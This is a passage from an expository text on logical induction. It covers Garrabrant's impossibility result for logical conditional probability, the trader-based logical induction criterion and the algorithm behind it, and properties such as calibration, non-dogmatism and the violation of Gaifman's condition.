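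The process that draws programs in the modified version of Demski's prior can also learn to trust M, because it accepts M's infinite list of sentences all at once. But nobody can say in advance when M might print a given sentence, so we don't know when an approximation becomes accurate. Constraints with time limits are meant to avoid this problem.

The post calls its argument for these properties "handwaving", and an update to the post describes a gap in that argument. A program that enforces a sound rule of logic may end up rejecting both s and not-s, and the process then removes the program. The reasoner would therefore expect even sound rules to stop applying eventually. *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's cartoon version of Eisenstat's result, still describes logical induction as the gold standard, although a logical inductor is not exactly Bayesian.

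### Conditioning on whole theories

The halving trick is older than the trolls. Garrabrant used it in September 2015, in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, to show that no function P(s given T), defined for every sentence s and every consistent theory T, can meet four conditions:

1. If T proves that exactly one of several sentences is true, their probabilities given T add up to 1.
2. P(s and r given T) = P(r given T) × P(s given T and r).
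3. If s proves every sentence in T, then adding T to another theory does not lower the probability of s.
4. P(s given T) is 1 only if T proves s.

We start with the empty theory and a sentence s that logic alone neither proves nor refutes. At each stage, we pick a sentence r such that the current theory proves neither "s implies r" nor "s implies not-r". Either r or not-r has probability at most 1/2 given s and the current theory, and we add to the theory the claim that s implies that one. By the first two conditions, this at least halves the odds on s, as in the troll's proof.

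Let T∞ be the theory containing all the added sentences. It does not prove not-s, because every addition was compatible with s. But not-s proves every sentence in T∞, since an implication is true whenever its first part is false. By the third condition, not-s is therefore at least as probable given T∞ as it was at any finite stage. Those probabilities tend to 1, so not-s has probability 1 given T∞, although T∞ does not prove it. This contradicts the fourth condition.

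The proof does not assume that P is computable. János Kramár objected in the comments that a good P need not handle arbitrary infinite theories, especially ones that no program can list. Benya Fallenstein answered that, with a suitable choice of sentences, a program could list T∞ if P were computable. Garrabrant asked whether the third condition is necessary. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, derived it from the first two for finite T, but the last step of the proof needs the condition for infinite T.

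Eisenstat's reasoner avoids the problem by giving up the second condition, because hearing a theorem is different from supposing it true. In the example with four likely sentences, "x implies t" starts with probability 3/4, and x has probability 3/8 after the reasoner hears that implication. The product is about 0.28, but the probability that x and t are both true is 0.25.

Steiner also called the result the opposite of Gaifman's condition, and the fourth condition is the source of the conflict. Let T consist of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, for a property φ about which logic alone settles nothing. T does not prove "for all x, φ(x)", so under the fourth condition the reasoner cannot be certain of the universal claim even after accepting every instance. But a reasoner that satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives the claim a positive probability at the start must become certain of it in the limit.

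## Logical induction: the criterion and the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a predictor's probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet. Their criterion, logical induction, requires only that no bettor with limited computing power can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one. It sets no fixed rule for responding to a proof, whereas a Bayesian reasoner follows one that a troll can exploit. In 2016 they proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion, and that any predictor meeting it both matches frequencies and respects logical relations before they are proved. Earlier predictors had achieved each of these only separately.

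### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Its price on day n, meaning stage n of the predictor's computation, is the predictor's probability Mₙ(φ). If Mₙ(φ) is 0.7, anyone can buy or sell shares in φ for 70 cents each, in any quantity, including fractions of a share.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the prices as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence, and the reasoner fills in one column a day. Writing the prices down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time. For example, most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count the 1s in a long sum to tell whether it is even.

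The theorems come from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences Dₙ on each day n, where each set includes all the sentences from the day before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A sentence that starts with "for all" or "there is" counts as a single unit, so a plausible world can make Goldbach's conjecture true and "100 is a sum of two primes" false. Such a world stays plausible until the deductive process outputs sentences that rule it out, such as "if Goldbach's conjecture is true, then 100 is a sum of two primes". If the process is for PA, the worlds that stay plausible forever are exactly those whose true sentences form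 a complete consistent extension of PA.

A program can find the plausible combinations of true and false for any finite list of sentences by writing out a truth table, which doesn't require interpreting the sentences. The deductive process gives the predictor only facts such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true" and "sentence 8517 is false."

### What a trader may do

For each day n, a trader has a strategy, which is a formula that takes the prices through day n and gives the number of shares to buy in each of finitely many sentences. A negative number means the trader sells shares, receiving the price at once and paying $1 per share if the sentence is true.

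If a trader buys s shares of φ at price p, its worth in a world W changes by

s × (W(φ) − p),

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. The trader starts with nothing and may go into debt, and its worth in W on day n is the sum of these changes for all its trades so far.

A trader must write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, using formulas that make the number of shares it buys a continuous function of the prices. The formulas can combine prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two numbers. They can also divide by max(1, x), where x is any value computed this way. A trader can't use the strategy "buy one share if the price is below 0.5", because the number of shares jumps at 0.5, but it can buy 10 × (0.5 − p) shares at price p.

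A trader can profit without estimating whether any sentence is true. For example, one trader compares the prices of φ and not-not-φ each day, buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. This is an advantage over methods such as EvOp, which combine the advice of many forecasters, because a forecaster has to predict the answers, while a trader can just correct an inconsistency between two prices.

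### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader exploits the prices if two things are true of its worth, taken over every day n and every world plausible on day n:

1. There is some limit b such that its worth is never below −b.
2. There is no limit to how high its worth can be.

The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices. A computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor over the deductive process.

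Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence first appears in Dₙ on day t, the trader may be down about t/2 dollars just before then, since a world in which 1 + 1 is not 2 is still plausible. From day t on, every share it has bought is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day. The trader exploits the prices because its net worth is bounded below but not above.

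A trader can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ by itself, and a trader spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each. Once the process outputs "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The second condition asks only that the gains be possible. A trader that collects more and more shares in Con(PA) for a total of $1 would count as exploiting the prices, because a world in which Con(PA) is true always remains plausible. The same goes for a trader that collects shares in its negation. (This is an odd way to count winnings, and it has large effects on what a logical inductor believes about sentences that PA leaves undecided.)

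### A sentence and its negation at 60 cents

Suppose φ and not-φ both cost 60 cents. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader owes $1 and is 20 cents ahead. If the prices stay the same, it can repeat this every day. After a thousand days it has sold two thousand shares, but it is $200 ahead in every plausible world and has never been behind in any.

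To make this a legal strategy, we have to remove the jump between selling and not selling. Let

sₙ = Mₙ(φ) + Mₙ(not-φ) − 1,

and let the trader sell sₙ shares of each sentence on day n, or buy them if sₙ is negative. It gains sₙ on each pair of shares, so it gains sₙ² that day.

| Price of φ | Price of not-φ | Trade in each sentence | Gain in every plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | sell 0.20 | $0.0400 |
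| 0.55 | 0.50 | sell 0.05 | $0.0025 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | none | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | buy 0.10 | $0.0100 |

After n days, the trader's worth in every plausible world is s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ². This is never negative, so the trader exploits the prices if the sum grows without bound. The trader cannot exploit a logical inductor, so there the sum stays bounded and sₙ tends to 0. The two prices may add up to 1.2 on a million days, but not on infinitely many.

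According to *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of the theory got this result from a rule that let traders exchange equal numbers of shares in a sentence and its negation for cash. If S costs 50 cents and not-S costs 45, a trader can buy one share of each for 95 cents and exchange the pair for a dollar. The published version doesn't need this rule, because it values a trader's holdings in worlds where exactly one of S and not-S is true.

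This trader never comes near a loss limit, but most traders have to take care not to exceed one. Suppose the price of φ keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader can buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents a share on each swing. If it buys 10 shares the first time, 100 the second and 1,000 the third, it has earned $22 before the third purchase and then spends $400. If φ is false, it is $378 down, and the possible loss grows about tenfold with each later batch. This trader does not exploit the prices, because its possible losses have no limit. A trader that holds at most one share at a time can never be more than 40 cents down, and it still gains 20 cents on every swing. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader like this, with the jumps in its trading smoothed out, to prove that a logical inductor's price for each sentence converges.

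### Why trades must vary continuously

A sentence about its own price shows what would go wrong without continuity. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents", which we can construct by Gödel's method of self-reference. Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise.

At a price of 49 cents, χ is true, so the trader pays 49 cents for a share worth $1. At 50 cents, χ is false, so the trader sells a share for 50 cents and owes nothing on it. Whatever the price, the trader gains at least 50 cents. By repeating this with a new sentence each time the last bet is settled, it could gain any amount, and no prices would meet the criterion.

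The trade depends on the price, but the price has to take account of the trade. Both conditions can be met if the quantity traded varies continuously with the price, because a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones then does neither at some price in between. The trader that buys 10 × (0.5 − p) shares does nothing at 50 cents. At 49.9 cents it buys a hundredth of a share and can gain about half a cent.

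One can read this restriction as a limit on how precisely traders see the prices, since a small enough change in price barely affects their trades. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the prices can be accurate about themselves only if something like continuity holds. They also suggest alternatives, such as hiding the prices from the traders and showing them only random answers that come out "true" as often as the price indicates.

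### Prices at which one trader gains almost nothing

The algorithm's first part finds prices that defeat a single trader whose strategy for the day is known. The strategy mentions finitely many sentences, say k of them, so a choice of prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1. We define a rule for adjusting the prices:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ that the trader buys at the old prices,

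cut off at 0 and 1 so that the result stays in the cube. Demand raises a price and sales lower it. The rule is continuous because the strategy is. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule that takes each point of a cube to a point of the same cube leaves at least one point where it is.

At such a point, the trader can buy φ only if the price is 1, since otherwise the price would rise. A share bought for $1 never makes a profit. Likewise, the trader can sell φ only if the price is 0, and then it receives nothing for the share. So at these prices the trader makes no profit in any world.

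For the trader that sells sₙ shares each of φ and not-φ, the rule leaves the prices unchanged exactly when they add up to 1. Applying the rule repeatedly may never produce such prices. If both prices start at 0.6, they both change to 0.4, then back to 0.6, and keep alternating forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't provide a quick way to find it.

The algorithm finds one by brute force. It tries every list of fractions until it reaches prices at which the trader's gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ in every world. It can check this because only the truth values of the k sentences matter, and there are 2ᵏ combinations. The search always succeeds, since the largest possible gain varies continuously with the prices and is at most 0 at the fixed point, so it is below 2⁻ⁿ for fractions close enough to that point. Over all the days together the trader gains less than

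1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1

dollar, and so does not exploit the prices.

*Bounded Oracle Induction* describes another way to construct the algorithm, using reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracles themselves. Their existence follows from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's.

### Joining all the traders into one

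The criterion requires the prices to defeat every polynomial-time trader at once, so the algorithm combines these traders into one and sets prices to defeat it. A commenter on Yuan's post calls this combined trader a super-bookie.

The algorithm first needs a list of the traders. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the list consists of pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, that trader does nothing that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears on the list.

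The algorithm gives each trader a budget of b dollars, because if it simply added up all the trades, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. It copies the trader's strategy until the day the trader could overspend, scales down that day's trade, and ignores the trader's later trades. For example, suppose a trader with a budget of $1 has lost 40 cents in some plausible world, and today's trade would lose another $1.20 there. The trader has 60 cents left in that world, so the algorithm halves the trade, or cuts it further if the trader could still overspend in another plausible world. The scaling factor is a continuous function of the day's prices, so the result is still a legal strategy.

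A trader that exploits the prices has limited losses, so a large enough budget never restricts its trades. Nobody knows in advance how large the budget must be, so the algorithm includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. It gives the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Together, the copies can lose at most the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is $2.

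On day n only the first n traders take part, so that the algorithm can compute the combined strategy in finite time. Each trader still has infinitely many possible budgets, but budgets above a certain size all have the same effect, and their weights add up to a simple fraction. A trader that joins late misses only finitely many trades, so if its gains would have been unlimited without the delay, they still are.

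### Why the result meets the criterion

On day n, the algorithm writes out the combined trader's strategy, which depends on past prices and on the prices the algorithm is about to choose. It then searches for prices at which this strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ.

Suppose some polynomial-time trader exploited the resulting prices. It is trader k on the list, for some k, and some budget b is large enough never to restrict it. The combined trader's worth is at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ times the worth of the copy of trader k with budget b, minus the $2 that the others may lose. The copy's worth has no upper limit, so the combined trader's has none either. But the combined trader gains less than $1, whatever happens. So no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices, and the algorithm is a logical inductor.

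The combined trader is not a polynomial-time trader, but the proof requires only that the algorithm can compute the trader's strategy.

Theorems affect the prices only through the traders' budgets. The search for prices does not use the deductive process, and it limits traders' gains in every world, plausible or not. Suppose the process outputs φ while the price of φ is 0.6. Traders that keep selling φ now lose 40 cents a share in every plausible world, and their budgets run out one by one. Traders that buy φ can no longer lose money on it, so their budgets do not limit these purchases. Once the sellers are gone and the buyers remain, the search must set a higher price.

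### How this differs from a Dutch book

According to the classical Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed around 1930, a rational reasoner should not accept any set of bets that is certain to lose money. Ellery Eells pointed out that a bookie who knows a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can arrange such a loss. For example, someone who has computed that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 can buy a share in that claim for 10 cents from anyone who hasn't, and the seller is then logically certain to lose 90 cents.

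Hacking's wider set of worlds permits the price of 10 cents, but also 90 cents. The logical induction criterion uses a similar set of worlds, but it also limits the bookie's computing power and involves a long series of bets.

| | Which worlds count | Who may bet | What the reasoner must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey and de Finetti | All logically possible worlds | Anyone | Any certain loss |
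| Hacking | Worlds the reasoner has not ruled out | Anyone | Any loss in all of those worlds |
| Garrabrant and colleagues | Worlds that fit the theorems so far | Polynomial-time traders with continuous strategies | Unlimited losses to a trader with limited risk |

A price of 9/10 for digit after digit is a mistake because the series is long enough for a trader to keep selling at that price and collect its winnings as the answers come in. No single bet could reveal the mistake, since no trader quick enough to place it knows the digit.

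Because of this leniency, a logical inductor can set absurd prices for any finite number of days. Suppose we replace its prices on the first trillion days with nonsense. If some trader exploited the new prices, another could memorise the nonsense, sit out the first trillion days, and then make the same trades at the original prices. That trader would exploit the original, which contradicts the assumption that it was a logical inductor. So the altered version still meets the criterion, even if it priced "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for a trillion days. I think the criterion should therefore be read as a standard for methods of learning. Unlike a classical Dutch book, it can't be used to fault any set of beliefs that a reasoner holds on a particular day.

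The choice of polynomial time is also somewhat arbitrary. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it partly for convenience, and the same construction works against traders limited to linear time, though the result learns fewer patterns. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that the choice matters less than it seems to, because an ordinary logical inductor viewed only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on is a logical inductor that withstands even exponential-time traders. The nth of these days is day 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and once n is large, that number is greater than a time exponential in n.

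### The cost of running it

The algorithm is far too slow to be practical. Suppose the combined strategy for some day mentions only 30 sentences. There are about 10⁶⁰ ways to price them in whole cents, and for each one the algorithm may have to check over a billion combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time, since it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They compare the algorithm to Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences, which is also a theoretical ideal.

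The number of days it needs can be enormous too. Consider again the trader that bets on φ and not-φ, and suppose it is number k on the list. It never loses money, so all its budgeted copies behave identically, and together they have the weight 2⁻ᵏ. The combined trader gains less than $1 and the other traders lose at most $2, so this trader can gain at most 3 × 2ᵏ dollars. It earns 4 cents on each day that both prices are 0.6. After it joins, then, there can be at most 75 × 2ᵏ such days. If k is 100, the proof allows about 10³² days of an error that a schoolchild could point out. (A programmer who cares about this error can put the trader first on the list, where the limit is 150 days.)

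For theorems, there is not even a bound of this sort. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence φ and each margin ε, a day after which the price of φ is always above 1 − ε if PA proves φ. We could then decide whether PA proves φ by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and one for a price at or below 1 − ε after the day computed for ε, where ε ranges over 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

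If PA proves φ, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If PA does not prove φ, the first search never succeeds, but a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence converges to something less than 1, so the second search eventually finds a price that is too low. One of the searches always stops and gives the right answer, so together they decide provability in PA, which no program can do. The assumed program therefore cannot exist for any logical inductor.

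This rules out a single computable guarantee that covers every theorem. It doesn't rule out useful guarantees about narrower classes of sentences, or reducing the number of days needed by computing for longer each day. Garrabrant and colleagues left these questions open. Four years later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) still listed as a gap the theory's lack of effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks.

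It is also hard to explain why a logical inductor changes a probability. When a Bayesian reasoner updates on a proof, we can point to the possibilities that the proof eliminated. A logical inductor's price moves because thousands of traders have gained or lost money in various worlds, and the search has found a new balance among them. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede that this mechanism is "not very transparent" and hope for a more principled understanding of the individual steps.

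People can still use logical inductors as an idealised model of a reasoner. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers a program that reads another program's code and has to judge whether the other will cooperate with it. Sometimes the program can find a proof, but until it does, it can act on a logical inductor's price for "the other program cooperates" as its degree of confidence.

Such a program would probably need to spend the most computation on its current opponent. The algorithm works through its list of traders in the same order whatever the question is, so it cannot concentrate on one problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Savage's problem of when a computation is worth doing therefore remains. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from decisions instead. It also does not assume that the agent is logically omniscient. The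 agent keeps testing every hypothesis that it can compute efficiently, and acts on those that lead to the rewards they predict.

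## What a logical inductor learns about patterns and universal claims

A logical inductor comes to believe every instance of a true universal claim such as Con(PA), often long before anyone could check the instance, but it never becomes certain of the claim itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove most properties of logical inductors by describing a quick trader that would exploit any prices that lacked the property.

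Let M be a logical inductor over PA, let Mₙ(φ) be its price for φ on day n, and let P(φ) be the limit of these prices.

### Prices that settle and fit together

The limit exists for every sentence, because if the price kept swinging, a trader that never holds more than one share could buy low and sell high forever.

The limits are also coherent. If PA proves φ but P(φ) is only 0.9, a trader can wait until the proof has been found and the price has settled, then buy a share every day, like the trader that bought "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. If PA refutes φ but P(φ) is 0.1, a trader can sell a share every day.

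Coherence could also fail for two sentences that PA proves are not both true. If P(φ) and P(ψ) are both 0.3 but P(φ or ψ) is 0.5, a trader can buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 50 cents and sell one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 60 cents. The share of "φ or ψ" pays what the trader owes on the other two, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day.

These traders have to start on the right day. No program can compute that day in general, but it is a fixed number, so some trader has it written into its code. The criterion covers every quick trader, including those that nobody could identify.

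### Theorems ahead of their proofs

Like Demski's 2012 prior, a logical inductor has a coherent limit, but its beliefs also become accurate early. For any quickly computable sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 if PA proves every sentence, however long the proofs are, and to 0 if PA refutes every sentence.

For example, suppose that a very slow program, prg, outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove this in general. PA can prove "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" for each particular n, with a proof that traces the program's run on n. The run may take far longer than n days, but the sentence takes almost no time to write down, so for large n the sentence's price is close to $1 by day n.

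If the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many of these days, a trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, and repeat this on the next such day. The trader would gain at least 10 cents each time and never risk more than $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. Once enough of them have turned out right, Hardy starts to trust the next one before checking it.

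Looking at sentence n on day n is just one choice. The sentences φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on also form a quickly computable sequence, so once n is large enough, the inductor assigns sentence n² a high probability by day n.

Traders enforce relations between sentences in the same way. PA proves for each n that exactly one of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true, so on day n the three prices add up to nearly 1. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices add up to nearly 3, even when nobody can tell which three. Every logical inductor is therefore inductively coherent.

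### One in ten for a digit of π

Let the nth sentence be "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which is computable but grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4). A program can eventually settle each of these sentences, so each price ends up at 0 or 1. The important price is the nth sentence's price on day n, when the answer is still infeasible to compute.

The theorem about such cases uses quick selections, which are rules for picking infinitely many sentences from a sequence. A quick selection has to decide about the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. It may use the prices up to day n, but only continuously, so it can pick a sentence partially, with a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose PA proves or refutes every sentence in a quickly computable sequence. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every quick selection, the proportion of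 theorems among the selected sentences tends to p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Mₙ(φₙ) tends to p for any such sequence.

If the sentences about π are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, their prices therefore tend to 10 cents. If the price were instead 7 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader could buy shares on those days. Its purchases are a quick selection, so about a tenth of its shares pay $1, and it gains at least 3 cents a share on average. To limit its risk, it never holds more than one share whose outcome is open. It may not have time to check whether an old bet has been settled, so it treats every bet as open until it finishes a check showing that the bet is settled.

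This resembles the generalised Benford test, but that test covers irreducible patterns, which have to approach their frequency at a stated rate. A pseudorandom sequence can approach its frequency at any rate, but it must also do so under selections that use the inductor's own prices.

Nobody has shown that the sentences about π meet the definition. Yuan pointed out in 2016 that it was still an open problem whether π is normal in base 10. Normality would imply that each digit appears a tenth of the time. If some quick method could predict the digits, the prices would have to reflect it, since otherwise a trader could use it to profit.

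Every logical inductor fails to learn some computable patterns. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". A program can determine whether χₙ is true by running the inductor M for n days, but Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1/2, so the inductor never learns to predict these sentences in time. Putnam used a similar argument to show that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that Solomonoff's method does nearly as well as any computable predictor but is not computable itself. A logical inductor is computable, but it competes only with traders much faster than itself.

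### How weak the calibration guarantee is

Take a quickly computable sequence of sentences that PA proves or refutes, and look only at the days when the price of φₙ is between 79 and 81 cents. Suppose there are infinitely many such days, and keep a running tally of the share of these sentences that are true. One would like the tally to approach 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove something weaker:

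1. If the tally converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%.
2. If the tally doesn't converge, it still comes back to that range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often.

If the tally stayed above 83% from some day on, a trader could spread a one-dollar stake thinly over a very long run of these shares. It would buy each share for at most 81 cents, and about 83% or more of the shares would pay out $1. After the last answer came in, the trader could start again with a longer run. This doesn't work if the tally keeps swinging, because the run might end when the tally is low.

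Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which even a sensible reasoner's tally swings. The first sentence says that one remote digit of π is even. The next ten sentences all say that a second digit is even, the next hundred all concern a third digit, and so on. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give every sentence a probability of 1/2. Suppose that the first six digits turn out as follows:

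| Group | Sentences in the group | Digit | Share of all sentences so far that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | even | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | odd | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | even | 91% |
| 4 | 1,000 | even | 99% |
| 5 | 10,000 | odd | 10% |
| 6 | 100,000 | even | 91% |

The tally passes through 50% only on its way from one extreme to the other. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that, by any given day, about 80% of the sentences priced at 80 cents have been true.

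A reasoner can be perfectly calibrated and still predict badly. If fewer than 80% of the sentences it assigns 80% are true, for example, it could correct the record by also assigning 80% to sentences it is sure are true. To rule this out, Garrabrant and colleagues consider the gap between a logical inductor's average price and the share of true sentences over any selection made by a quick method. The gap comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0, so no quick method can find a stable bias.

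Feedback gives a stronger result. The gap always tends to 0 if a quick selection is so sparse that a polynomial-time program can work out whether each selected sentence is true before the next one comes up. In the example, we could select one sentence, wait long enough to compute its digit, and then select a sentence from the next group to begin. Each digit then counts at most once, as in EvOp.

The prices can be right even while the tally fluctuates. If the digits look random within every selection that is sparse in roughly this way, the price of the nth sentence tends to 1/2.

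### No certainty without proof

A logical inductor is non-dogmatic in the limit. If PA does not prove φ, then P(φ) < 1, and if PA does not refute φ, then P(φ) > 0.

Suppose PA does not refute φ but the price of φ tends to 0. A trader buys one share when the price is below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It spends less than $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without bound. Since PA never refutes φ, some plausible world always makes φ true, and the trader's net worth in such worlds also grows without bound. For the other half of the theorem, a trader sells φ as its price approaches $1.

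The theorem is only about the limit, since the prices on any finite number of days can be nonsense.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how far the limit must stay from 0 and 1. If PA neither proves nor refutes φ, then

C × 2^(−κ(φ)) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that depends on the inductor. Simple sentences therefore keep more of a margin than complicated ones.

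A further theorem covers any infinite list of sentences that a program can print and that is consistent with PA. For each such list, there is some ε > 0 such that a logical inductor's limiting price for the conjunction of the first n sentences is at least ε for every n. The whole list therefore has positive probability, whereas giving each sentence an independent probability of 1/2 would give the list probability 0.

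### Where it breaks Gaifman's condition

PA does not prove Con(PA), so P(Con(PA)) is below 1. Gaifman's condition requires it to be 1, because PA proves every instance. The same happens with every true Π1 sentence U that PA cannot prove, and the bound above gives a minimum size for the violation:

1 − P(U) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(U)).

No trader corrects this, because a bet on Con(PA) never settles. A trader can buy Con(PA) at 90 cents, but PA never rules out the worlds in which Con(PA) is false, so the money stays tied up forever. A trader that buys an instance of Con(PA) instead gets its money back with a profit when the instance is proved, and can bet again.

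The inductor also violates the condition for claims about experience. Add a new property H to the language, with H(x) meaning that toss x comes up heads. Let U be "every toss comes up heads" and Cₙ the conjunction of its first n instances. PA is consistent with the infinite list "not U", H(0), H(1), H(2) and so on, so the theorem about infinite lists gives an ε > 0 with P(not-U and Cₙ) ≥ ε for every n. It follows that

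P(U given Cₙ) ≤ 1 − ε,

no matter how many heads the reasoner has seen. But P(Cₙ) also stays at or above ε, so the probability that the next toss is heads tends to 1. This is the reasoner with the strange third world again.

This openness is useful because conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence ψ that is consistent with PA gives a logical inductor over PA + ψ. Someone who accepts Con(PA) can therefore add it later, and someone who wants to explore a theory in which PA is "inconsistent" can add its negation.

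### Programs that never halt

In place of certainty about the universal claim, a logical inductor offers a belief about deadlines. Let q be a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from PA and halts if it finds one. It never halts, but PA cannot prove this. Now choose any computable function f, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Mₙ("q halts within f(n) steps") tends to 0 as n grows.

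The result follows from the earlier theorem, because these sentences form a quickly computable sequence and PA refutes each one by running q for f(n) steps. The sentences are quick to write down because they contain a program for f rather than the digits of f(n). If the price stayed above 10 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling one share at a time and waiting for each run to finish. The result also holds for a quickly computable list of different programs, as long as none of them halts.

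| Claim about q | Can PA refute it? | What happens to the price |
|---|---|---|
| q halts within a trillion steps | yes | tends to 0 |
| q halts within Ack(n, n) steps, priced on day n | yes, for every n | tends to 0 |
| q halts eventually | no | tends to a positive number |

Each particular step at which q might halt has a limiting probability of 0, so the positive probability in the last row is assigned to theories in which q halts after a nonstandard number of steps.

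A predictor that assumes each program will run forever until it sees the program halt would pass this test too. But a logical inductor also has to recognise programs that do halt. Given a quickly computable list of them, the probability it assigns on day n to "the nth program halts" tends to 1, even if the programs run for far longer than n days. It also learns to expect no contradiction from PA in proofs of up to f(n) symbols. Given a quickly computable list of inconsistent theories, it learns that they are inconsistent before anyone finds the contradictions. If a list mixes programs that halt slowly with programs that never halt, there may be no quick way to tell them apart, and the theorems don't guarantee that the inductor will.

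The finite form also applies to Π2 sentences. Suppose that a program halts on every input but PA cannot prove it. Each instance, "the program halts on input n", is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it, and the price of the nth instance on day n tends to 1 as n grows. This includes the program Q from Sawin and Demski's theorem. The method stops working one level higher, for example with the claim that every program on some list halts on only finitely many inputs. The instances of this claim are Σ2 sentences, and PA may be unable to prove them even when they are true. A logical inductor may then remain uncertain about both the instances and the universal claim.

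### Whether bounded instances are enough

Anyone who relies on Con(PA) relies on it for a limited time. An engineer who runs a proof-checker for ten years needs the checker not to find a proof of 0 = 1 in that time. Carnap made this argument about bridges and the laws of mechanics, and the theorem about halting supports it in arithmetic. Levine discusses programs that cooperate only if they can prove within a fixed budget that their opponent will cooperate. The question is bounded there too, because each game ends.

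Suppose a ticket pays $1 if q ever halts, and its price settles at 10 cents. For any computable schedule of deadlines, the inductor eventually gives a probability near 0 to the ticket paying in time. Someone who needs the money by a deadline should then pay almost nothing for the ticket, which is worth 10 cents only to a buyer who doesn't care when it pays.

Bayesian statisticians also study learning about only the near future. Two reasoners' opinions merge weakly if their forecasts of the next observation converge, even if they never agree about the whole infinite sequence. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) shows that a data sequence guarantees weak merging between a reasoner's prior and every computable prior close enough to it exactly when the sequence obeys every algorithmically testable statistical law that the reasoner's prior implies.

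The ticket example can also support the opposite conclusion. The ticket will never pay, and the reasoner has learned that it won't pay by any deadline the reasoner can compute, yet the reasoner still prices it at 10 cents. On a natural view, a reasoner that remains unsure of a true law after unlimited time has failed to learn it. The remaining doubt also doesn't measure how well the law has held up. By the argument about the hundred numbers, some true Π1 sentences have limiting probabilities of about one in a hundred, although every instance checks out, as it does for Con(PA).

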